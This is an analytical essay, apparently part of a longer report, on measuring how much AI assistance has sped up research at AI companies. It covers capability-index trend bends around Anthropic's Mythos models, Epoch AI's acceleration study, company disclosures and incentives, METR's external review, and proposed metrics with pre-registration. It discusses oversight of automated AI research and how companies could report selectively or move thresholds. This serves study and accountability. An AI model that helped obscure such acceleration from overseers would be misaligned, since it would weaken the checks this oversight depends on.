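The time it takes one company's models to catch up with another's gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the gap at about three months in October 2025, and an October 2026 estimate for cyber capabilities alone was six to seven months. These estimates may be too low, since *How far behind are open models* reports that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

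Leads among closed models can be shorter. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 153.5 on the index when it came out in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched that score 23 days later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 after 11 weeks, and Meta's Muse Spark after less than five months. The scores are uncertain by several points, so these intervals are approximate.

Such lags usually compare a new model with the first closed model to reach the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis to calculate that the open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. By then, the best closed model scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 51. The 3.4-month lag does not measure how long GLM-5.2's developers would need to reach 60.

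Capability lags also differ from technique lags, the time between one laboratory finding a technique and another having it. A company may understand a technique long before it has enough chips to use it at scale. Meta's Llama-3-405B matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4 came out, but the scores do not show how much of that delay was due to missing ideas rather than missing computing power. A company can also catch up by a different method, or by distillation, training its model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation copies some of the stronger model's abilities without revealing how its developers produced them.

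Suppose a leading laboratory finds a technique in January and releases a model that uses it in June. A follower finds the same technique in March but cannot release an equally capable model until October. The capability lag is four months and the technique lag is two. If the follower had caught up in October by distilling the leader's model, the capability lag would still be four months, but only the leader would have the technique.

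## Reading AI's contribution from the pace of capability gains

Analysts who use trials, surveys and code counts measure people's work and then try to convert it into progress. In the top-down method, an analyst instead starts with progress, fitting a trend to the capability scores of a laboratory's successive models, looking for a bend, and asking whether AI assistance caused it. The scores already reflect the effects of slow reviews, useless code and scarce chips, because anything that holds back research also holds back the models. But they also reflect everything else the laboratory did, so a bend alone doesn't show that AI assistance caused it.

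### How to measure a bend

Single benchmarks are a poor basis for a long trend, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts models and questions on one scale. In a common version, each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

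chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Analysts can compare two models that took mostly different tests if enough other models have taken overlapping sets of tests.

The slope ratio depends heavily on where the analyst puts the break. Suppose a laboratory releases a model every four months, and the first four score 140, 144, 148 and 152. Two months after the fourth, it releases a fifth that scores 160. The early pace is 12 points a year. For the later pace, we can draw a straight line from the model at the break to the newest one:

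| Break at | Gain since then | Later pace per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 16 points in 10 months | 19.2 | 1.6 |
| Third model | 12 points in 6 months | 24 | 2 |
| Fourth model | 8 points in 2 months | 48 | 4 |

All three ratios come from a single model that departed from the trend. If the laboratory had released it two months later, the last ratio would have been 2 instead of 4.

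### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced its own version of the index in the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. This version combines Epoch AI's public scores with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. Anthropic then fitted two lines to the scores of the Claude models that had each set a new company record. It did this three times, placing the break between the lines at a different one of the three models before Mythos Preview each time.

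With the break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3.

Anthropic checked these results by leaving out families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index as of each past release date to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. It described the slope ratio as relatively stable in these checks, but concluded that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and method. It was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, few of which were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

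The published error bars are probably too narrow. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, this method gives error bars only about half as wide as drawing a whole new set of benchmarks would.

A model's distance from the old trend is easier to interpret than the slope ratio. In the system card for Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted a line of 13.6 points a year to its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend, and Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it. A five-month lead doesn't imply that later models will keep improving four times as fast.

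### Anthropic's reasons for crediting people

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. The most direct reason came from interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify, who had made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic could not publish the details, but it gave external reviewers more information.

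Interviews of this kind are better at establishing who had an idea than when it would have come without AI. Suppose a researcher has an idea in October because AI helped her finish her previous project a month early. She could truthfully say that the idea was hers and that AI played no significant part in it. But without AI, the company would have had the idea in November.

Anthropic also followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it first seemed or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that following up only on positive claims could bias the result. The follow-ups would miss small time savings, such as an hour here and there, because nobody claims those as major contributions.

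The third reason was that Anthropic converted the fourfold staff uplift into a progress multiplier below 2. The fourth was that Anthropic argued that if AI had caused the bend, this would point to earlier models, not Mythos Preview.

That last argument is not evidence about what caused the bend. Greenblatt replies in his Redwood Research essay that stronger models should bring a still larger acceleration. If he is right, an AI-caused bend would be a reason to think the new model is closer to the threshold. His reasoning also implies a test, because a bend caused by AI should steepen as researchers use better models.

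### What later models scored

Anthropic has since published three more sets of scores. It recalculates the whole index each time, so the same model's score can change between system cards (95% intervals in brackets):

| Model | June 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 (156.2–162.8) | – | – |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | 159.5 (156.3–165.5) |
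| Opus 5 | – | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | 160.7 (157.4–167.1) |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) |

Mythos 5 came two months after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher, a pace of about 14 points a year, which is close to the old trend. It was about as far above the trend line as Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered this inconsistent with compounding acceleration, because gains that compounded from one model to the next would have moved Mythos 5 further above the line.

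This conclusion is too strong to draw from two models. If the errors in their scores are independent, the pace of improvement between them could have been anything from negative to about three times the old trend. The errors are probably correlated, since both models were scored on many of the same tests, so the real range may be narrower. Mythos Preview also had little time to contribute, because much of the research behind a model released in June must have taken place before staff had used Mythos Preview for long.

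In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5 and did not suggest a further change of slope, though it called the picture "not conclusive". It left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation as a model that had not advanced the frontier, even though its score was nominally a record. Including Opus 5 would have lowered the calculated recent pace, because it gained less than a point in six weeks.

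However, Opus 5 looks more impressive compared with earlier Opus models. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the old trend and Opus 5 was well above it, so progress from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 must have been faster than the trend. Zvi thinks Mythos Preview was above trend because it was a larger model. If so, a line through the company's best models mixes changes in size with changes in research speed, and comparing models of similar size would be a better way to detect changes in research speed.

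By September, Anthropic had five months of scores after the jump. Twelve weeks after Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher, a pace of about 11 points a year. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend line upward once but had not permanently sped up later progress, and that its models had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Combined with Greenblatt's reasoning, the return to the old pace is moderate evidence that AI did not cause most of the April jump.

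The public scores can also miss progress that stays inside the company. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, about a month of progress, but did much better on a test of whether it could do the work of Anthropic's researchers. Zvi guesses that the index understates this model's abilities because Anthropic did not give it many general skills.

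### An earlier bend across the industry

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of progress across several companies: Epoch's own capabilities index, METR's time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from the WeirdML test. It compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

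A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler one, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted scores they had not been fitted to. For the capabilities index, it fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the data and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the next six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in several ways, because more frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is.

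Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, performed best across those three. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate.

The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts at each task and cannot use external tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in recent training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a bend reliably. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in other fields.

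Epoch AI dates the change to 2024, when developers also began using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computing power for each answer. These changes came within months of each other, so their effects cannot be separated by looking at the trend alone.

### Were AI assistants useful enough in time?

Coding agents can hardly explain why capability gains sped up in 2024. Anthropic's code output per engineer was still flat that year, and METR's first trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down in early 2025. AI may still have helped reasoning models arrive sooner by generating training data and grading answers, even if it saved researchers no time.

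The dates fit better for the April 2026 jump. In the last quarter of 2025, when researchers were probably working on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers merged 2.5 times as much code as in 2024. Under Kwa's simple formula with Greenblatt's constants, that would make progress about 1.19 times as fast, raising the pace from 15.5 points a year to about 18.5. Even Anthropic's lowest slope ratio implies 28.8 points a year, so AI would account for less than a quarter of the increase. The constants are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for coding help to explain the whole jump.

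AI assistance takes months to affect the index. Suppose a company's staff get a better agent in January and use it to develop training methods until June. The company trains a model with those methods over the summer and releases it in October. The trend will look unchanged for nine months, although research has been faster since January. Improvements to the last stages of training can reach users sooner, so a gradual rise in AI help will probably produce a gradual curve rather than a sharp bend at one model.

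METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as before October 2025. This doesn't necessarily contradict the September scores, because Anthropic acknowledged that month that its indicators lag and that it would have difficulty measuring very recent acceleration. METR also used unpublished data and a different comparison period.

### Different causes, the same curve

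The shape of the trend can rule out some explanations but rarely leaves only one:

| Shape of the trend | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| One jump, then the old pace | A larger model, or a single new method |
| A new, steady pace | Faster growth in computing power, a new kind of training that keeps improving, or a constant amount of AI help |
| An ever faster pace | AI help that grows with each model, or spending that grows ever faster |
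| The old pace throughout | No change, or AI help that offsets a slowdown |

The last row matters because Anthropic used the trend to rule out acceleration, reasoning in April that if overall progress has not sped up, AI has almost certainly not sped it up either. This inference can fail when new ideas become harder to find. If a laboratory gains 14 points every year but would have gained only 10 this year without AI because ideas were harder to find, the slope ratio is 1 but the AI-attributable acceleration is 1.4.

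Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. In September, the company called its staff's use of recent models "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". If that is right, the pace would have fallen without AI, so a flat trend shows only that progress hasn't sped up, and AI's contribution could still be large.

The slope ratio also depends on the scale. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every six months, from one hour to two, four and eight. The pace is constant when measured in doublings, which gives a slope ratio of 1, but in hours the gains are 1, 2 and 4, so the last gain is four times the first. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which corresponds to counting doublings. Index points have no natural unit, so gaining twice as many points per year doesn't necessarily mean that research is twice as fast.

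### Measuring compute efficiency

Compute efficiency does have a natural unit. A laboratory can ask how much less computing power its newest methods need to reach the same score as last year's. This also removes the growth of training runs from the comparison. Two laboratories with the same slope ratio can then look very different. Assume that progress is proportional to the logarithm of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

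| Year | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Slope ratio | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3x | 3x | 9x | 1 | 1 |
| Laboratory A | 27x | 3x | 81x | 2 | 1 |
| Laboratory B | 3x | 27x | 81x | 2 | 3 |

Laboratory A accelerated its capability gains by using more chips, while its research progressed no faster than usual. Laboratory B made three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year.

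A modest increase in training compute might explain why Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above trend on Anthropic's index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index. If the same increase in training compute adds as many points, and the two indexes have similar scales, 5.8 points correspond to about 2.4 times the usual effective compute. Anthropic could test this explanation by training smaller models of equal size with its old and new methods and comparing their scores.

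Such tests can miss methods that help only at full scale. They also need a fixed limit on the computing power a model uses per question, or a model that uses more will appear to have learned more efficiently. Even if the tests showed that Anthropic resembled laboratory B, Anthropic would still have to estimate how much of the threefold gain came from AI, new researchers and extra chips for experiments.

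## What developers report, what they gain from it and who checks

Companies hold most of the data needed to estimate AI's contribution to research progress, and they decide how much of it to publish. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic concluded for one model after another that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress. The evidence behind that conclusion kept changing, partly because the models became too capable for the existing tests.

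### The evidence behind Anthropic's verdicts

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". It based this rating on what Claude Opus 4.6 could do rather than on how fast the company was progressing. Anthropic believed that the model could not fully automate AI research and that this was enough to keep the risk low for the time being.

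By then, the company's own test suites gave this belief little support. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one suite. Another suite was based partly on scaled-down versions of Anthropic's research projects. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on it would rule out a model matching an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the company relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff. It also estimated how much more computing power the previous model would have needed to match the new one. The estimate suggested that exponential progress had been fairly steady for about a year, but Anthropic had "low confidence" in it.

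METR objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only set the direction. Suppose setting the direction took a tenth of researchers' time before AI, and AI did everything else instantly. Researchers would then work ten times as fast. Overall progress would be about 2.7 times as fast under Greenblatt's central constants, even though the company would still need people to run its research.

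In its April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed the pace of progress itself, relying on interviews with the researchers behind its recent gains and on its conversion of the fourfold staff estimate into a multiplier below 2.

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in a similar way in July. The model beat the human thresholds on all but two of the automated research tasks, and Anthropic no longer based its verdict on those tasks. The company had made one of them harder by starting from code that was already well optimized. Opus 5 made that code 14 times as fast, compared with 8 times for Mythos 5. The harder task can distinguish the two models, but it can't measure how much faster Anthropic's research has become.

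Anthropic called its staff's daily experience with Opus 5 the most significant factor in its determination. The model did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. But that experience bears on only one of the two ways to meet the threshold, which is whether AI could replace the staff. The claim that AI had not doubled progress rests on the capability index and internal measures. These measures combine staff productivity estimates with indicators of how much research AI assists. Anthropic read them as showing a meaningful acceleration that fell short of a sustained doubling and was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. It publishes only a limited part of these measures "for competitive reasons".

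Outsiders can therefore follow the index but not most of the other evidence, and the index may take months to reflect faster research. Anthropic added that if Opus 5 had been a large practical advance over Mythos 5, its staff would have adopted it more than they had. This is reasonable evidence about one release, but it can't show whether all of Anthropic's models together had doubled the pace of research, because staff may have been content with Mythos 5.

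In August, Anthropic kept its conclusion but was less confident in it. In its second risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer captured improvements in its models. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the risk from automated research as "low" and treats this as unchanged, although the February report rated it "very low".

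The August report also used a newer test, CoBench, which measures how often a model finds the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic has already solved. According to Zvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. However, Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which made the test harder. If, for example, it removed 40 of 100 problems, a model that solved all 40 and 62.8% of the rest would score about 78% on the full set. The gap between Model 2's score and 85% therefore depends partly on which problems Anthropic kept.

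Anthropic regards a doubling of the pace of progress as a potential early warning. The danger it considers most relevant is AI-driven research multiplying effective scale by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, that range is about 3 to 10 times the normal pace on a logarithmic scale. The lower end is not far above a doubling, so a verdict that comes several months late might be too late to serve as a warning.

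In September, Anthropic still placed its models below the threshold, although its stock-market filing told investors that it might soon meet it.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose

Chan and colleagues summarize the three companies' thresholds, which differ as much as their published figures do:

| Company | Threshold for automated research | Main published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers, or progress doubles for reasons likely related to automation | Staff estimates, code volume, share of work that Claude leads, capability index |
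| OpenAI | For High capability, an effect like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Agents' success rates and running time, and what staff would give up to keep them |
| Google DeepMind | A model could significantly accelerate AI development | AI's share of new code, savings from AlphaEvolve |

Only Anthropic's wording requires an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without AI. OpenAI could test for High capability by measuring how much a model helps its researchers, without explaining why its models have improved. It would still need to know how those researchers worked in 2024, which gets harder to reconstruct each year.

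The published figures also can't be used to compare the companies. The time agents spend running measures how much they are used, Google's share of AI-generated code depends on a counting rule that the company has not fully explained, and AlphaEvolve's savings come from individual optimizations. OpenAI's chief scientist ranked research investment and computing power ahead of automation, but that ranking includes no figure to compare with Anthropic's statement that AI's effect is less than a doubling.

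### What companies gain from a large or a small figure

Anthropic says it withholds data for competitive reasons, but this does not show whether the data would raise or lower the estimate. Most other claims about motive are inferences from what a company stands to gain.

Reporting that AI contributed a lot to its research is good advertising for a company that sells coding tools. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results for marketing and recruiting, and warn that companies may not report weak ones. Investors may also pay more for a company whose products seem to speed up its own research.

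A large figure can also support a political argument, because evidence of rapid acceleration strengthens the case for slowing AI development. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic published its eightfold rise in code output together with a statement that slowing development, if it were possible, "would likely be a good thing". That doesn't prove that Anthropic chose the figure for this purpose, and the article argues that the company understated the risks.

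A small contribution delays obligations. Zvi lists four projects that Anthropic plans to complete by the time its models reach the threshold:

- ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for problems
- systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour that include studying the model's internal workings
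- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do

Zvi thinks Anthropic is not close to finishing all of them, so a later verdict would give it more time. Chan and colleagues add that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention. Detailed evidence of a large effect could also show rivals how a company divides its computing power.

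Anthropic has published a fourfold uplift for staff, an eightfold rise in code and a judgment that AI speeds up progress by less than a factor of 2. These claims can all be true, because the first two describe people's work, and with Greenblatt's central constants both translate into less than a doubling of progress. The company's record therefore doesn't fit a simple story of exaggeration or concealment.

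Some of Anthropic's smaller choices made it easier to conclude that the risk was very low. It relied on a staff survey after a model had passed a test limit, and it questioned only the staff who had given worrying answers. Other choices worked against that conclusion. Leaving Opus 5 out of the slope calculation made the measured pace higher, and Anthropic also disclosed Model 2 and its own falling confidence. Zvi credits the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to.

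Zvi also expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If he is right, crossing a threshold has milder consequences for the company than its written policy implies, so it has less incentive to report a small figure.

### METR's access and its limits

On March 6, METR started its official review of the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic gave METR a non-public document containing an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for acceleration, and details of the staff survey. A small METR team could discuss the material with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel.

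The two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic read METR's text before publication. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication altogether, but did neither. METR could have told readers about any redactions. It was also free to say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if the review had never been published. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

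METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report. It judged the report's own evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion and wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on the report alone.

METR also asked for an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, because Anthropic was using AI research as an early proxy for those fields. Anthropic's August report looked at several other fields, but sometimes with little evidence. For robotics, the only evidence Zvi found was one interviewee's estimate that AI had sped up research by 10%.

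METR published two versions of its review. The original assesses the February report as METR received it, and the updated version takes into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Readers can compare the two to see which faults the review led Anthropic to address.

An earlier review of sabotage risk had a similar outcome. Anthropic reports that METR and an internal team saw unpublished evidence and agreed with the company's assessment of the level of risk, but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. An outside reviewer can therefore agree with a conclusion without endorsing the measurements behind it.

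METR's review of the February report also came late. By the time it was published in May, Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report. According to Zvi, it had not requested one for the August report, although METR later reviewed that report's section on automated research.

That autumn, METR's assessment went further and estimated how much of Anthropic's speed-up was due to AI, but Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking the reasoning.

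### What companies could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and rate how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive to publish. These seven bear most directly on attribution:

| Metric | Use in estimating AI's contribution | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency gains | Measures progress, whatever its cause | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
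| Staff views on productivity | Gives researchers' own estimates of uplift | High | Low |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Covers judgement as well as code | Low to moderate | High |
| Researchers' time by activity | Gives the share of work that AI could speed up | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Headcount and performance | Controls for growth in staff | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
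| Computing power by use | Separates experiments from AI assistance | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute's share of research spending | Helps set the weights in growth accounting | High | Moderate |

The staff estimates are the easiest to publish but the least reliable. Figures on how a company divides its computing power would be among the most useful controls, but they would reveal its resources and research productivity to rivals. This may help explain why companies have published many staff estimates and much less about how they use their chips.

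One of Kwa's guesses is that coding took half of researchers' time before AI. Time records would replace this guess if a company began collecting them early enough. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting them with software that uses AI to classify the activity on a researcher's screen. The software would miss time spent thinking away from the computer, and staff might object to the surveillance.

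In the survey on high-stakes decisions, researchers would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. A company could include these questions in the approval process for large training runs. The answers would help test Anthropic's claim that AI speeds up engineering more than judgement, although researchers might play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

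METR recommends tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs because they could give earlier warning than staff surveys. Chan and colleagues caution that many of their metrics register automation only after it has happened. Even a complete set could miss a sudden change. If AI automated everything except setting the research direction, the metrics might show extensive automation but little acceleration. Automating that last activity could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. Citing a 2026 workshop report by Helen Toner and colleagues, Chan and colleagues also note that headcount could stay high or even grow while activities like setting the research direction still depend on people.

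Chan and colleagues suggest that companies protect commercial secrets by reporting some metrics confidentially to governments, which could use industry-wide totals. Outside organisations could run the staff surveys using the same protocol, making the results easier to compare and trust.

Existing laws cover only part of this reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, but a company could do so without publishing an estimate of AI's contribution to its research. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of computing power. Anthropic makes capability determinations under both its voluntary policy and the framework it wrote to comply with such laws, so regulators may have a reason to ask how it reached them.

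### Choosing the analysis before seeing the results

Even with better metrics, a company can report selectively if it chooses among them after seeing the results. Suppose it has five measures of how much AI speeds up its progress. The true factor is 1.7, and each measure has an independent error of about 20%. The lowest of the five will typically be about 1.35 and the highest about 2.15. The company could report either without falsifying anything, and so choose whether to appear above or below a threshold of 2. It would lose that choice if it promised in advance to publish all five, or their median.

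A limit set in advance also needs a rule for what happens when a model exceeds it. Anthropic had a limit of 0.6 on its research tests, but when Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, the company based its conclusion mainly on a survey. A stricter rule would name the next test beforehand and treat the capability as present until that test ruled it out. It could also state how many tasks a model may master before the company has to replace the test suite.

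The company could decide how to convert staff uplift into progress before it surveys its staff. Within Greenblatt's range of plausible labour exponents, a fourfold uplift can give a result above or below 2, so anyone who chose the exponent after seeing the survey results could pick one that gave the verdict they wanted.

The missing counterfactual is the most important thing to record early. At the start of each year, a laboratory could give an outside reviewer a sealed forecast of how much its models would improve without AI assistance, based on its planned staff and chips. It would also submit a formula for adjusting the forecast if it hired more people or bought more chips than planned. Dividing the actual gain by the adjusted forecast would give an estimate of the acceleration. The forecast might still be wrong, or deliberately too high, but the laboratory could not change it to suit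 the result. After several years, the reviewer could check whether the laboratory's errors all biased the estimate in the same direction.

For a trial or staggered rollout, the laboratory could register the teams, the order of access, the main measure of output and the end date. It would publish the result even if managers stopped the study early, and it would have no veto over the reviewer. A public list of registered studies would also let outsiders count the results the laboratory had not released.
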